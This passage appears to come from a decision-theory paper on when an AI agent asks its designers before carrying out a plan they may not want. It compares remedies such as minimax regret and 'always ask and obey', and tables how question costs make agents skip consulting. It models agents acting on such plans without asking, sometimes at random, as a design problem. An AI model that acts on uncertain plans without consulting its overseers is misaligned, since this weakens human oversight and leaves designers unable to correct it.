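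Whether the remedy works also depends on the benchmark for regret. Suppose the agent measures regret against what it would have done had it known for certain whether the designers wanted the plan. Acting at once then has an expected regret of 2, from the half of cases in which the plan is unwanted. Asking and obeying has an expected regret of 7(1 − q), which could be 3.5. The difference is again 1.5, and even with a coin the agent gains nothing by asking. Regan and Boutilier's method measures regret against each possible reward, so using it unchanged would not stop the agent from refusing to ask.

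### What changes when questions cost something

If each question reduces the agent's payoff by c, the reliability that the first two remedies require rises from 5/7 to (5 + c)/7. If c is 1.3 or more, no agent should ask, because even an answer that is right 90% of the time isn't worth the loss. The table shows how smaller values of c affect each remedy.

| Remedy | Free question | Cost of 0.5 | Cost of 1 |
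|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers: lowest q at which the agent asks | 71% | 79% | 86% |
| Single prior for the query: lowest expected q at which it asks | 71% | 79% | 86% |
| Always ask and obey: worst expected value | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Minimise regret: chance that the agent asks | 100% | 62% | 23% |

As the cost c of asking rises, the regret-minimising agent asks less often, with probability 1 − c/1.3, rather than stopping at a single threshold. It may regret incurring the cost for a worthless answer or missing a good answer by not asking, so it randomises here too to limit its largest regret. Designers would then find that the same agent sometimes consults them about a plan and sometimes carries out an identical plan without asking.

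An agent that is indifferent about asking, as the maxmin agent is if q runs from 0.5 to 0.7, will not ask if asking has even a small downside. Designers who want to hear about such plans would have to require the agent to ask.

In the unclear-intent case, if each question carries a penalty of 0.8, an expected-utility maximiser with p = 0.5 carries out the plan without asking, because an answer is worth only 0.6 to it. The maxmin agent asks, because an answer is worth 0.96 to it. A designer who set the penalty by watching one of these agents would misjudge how often the other would ask.
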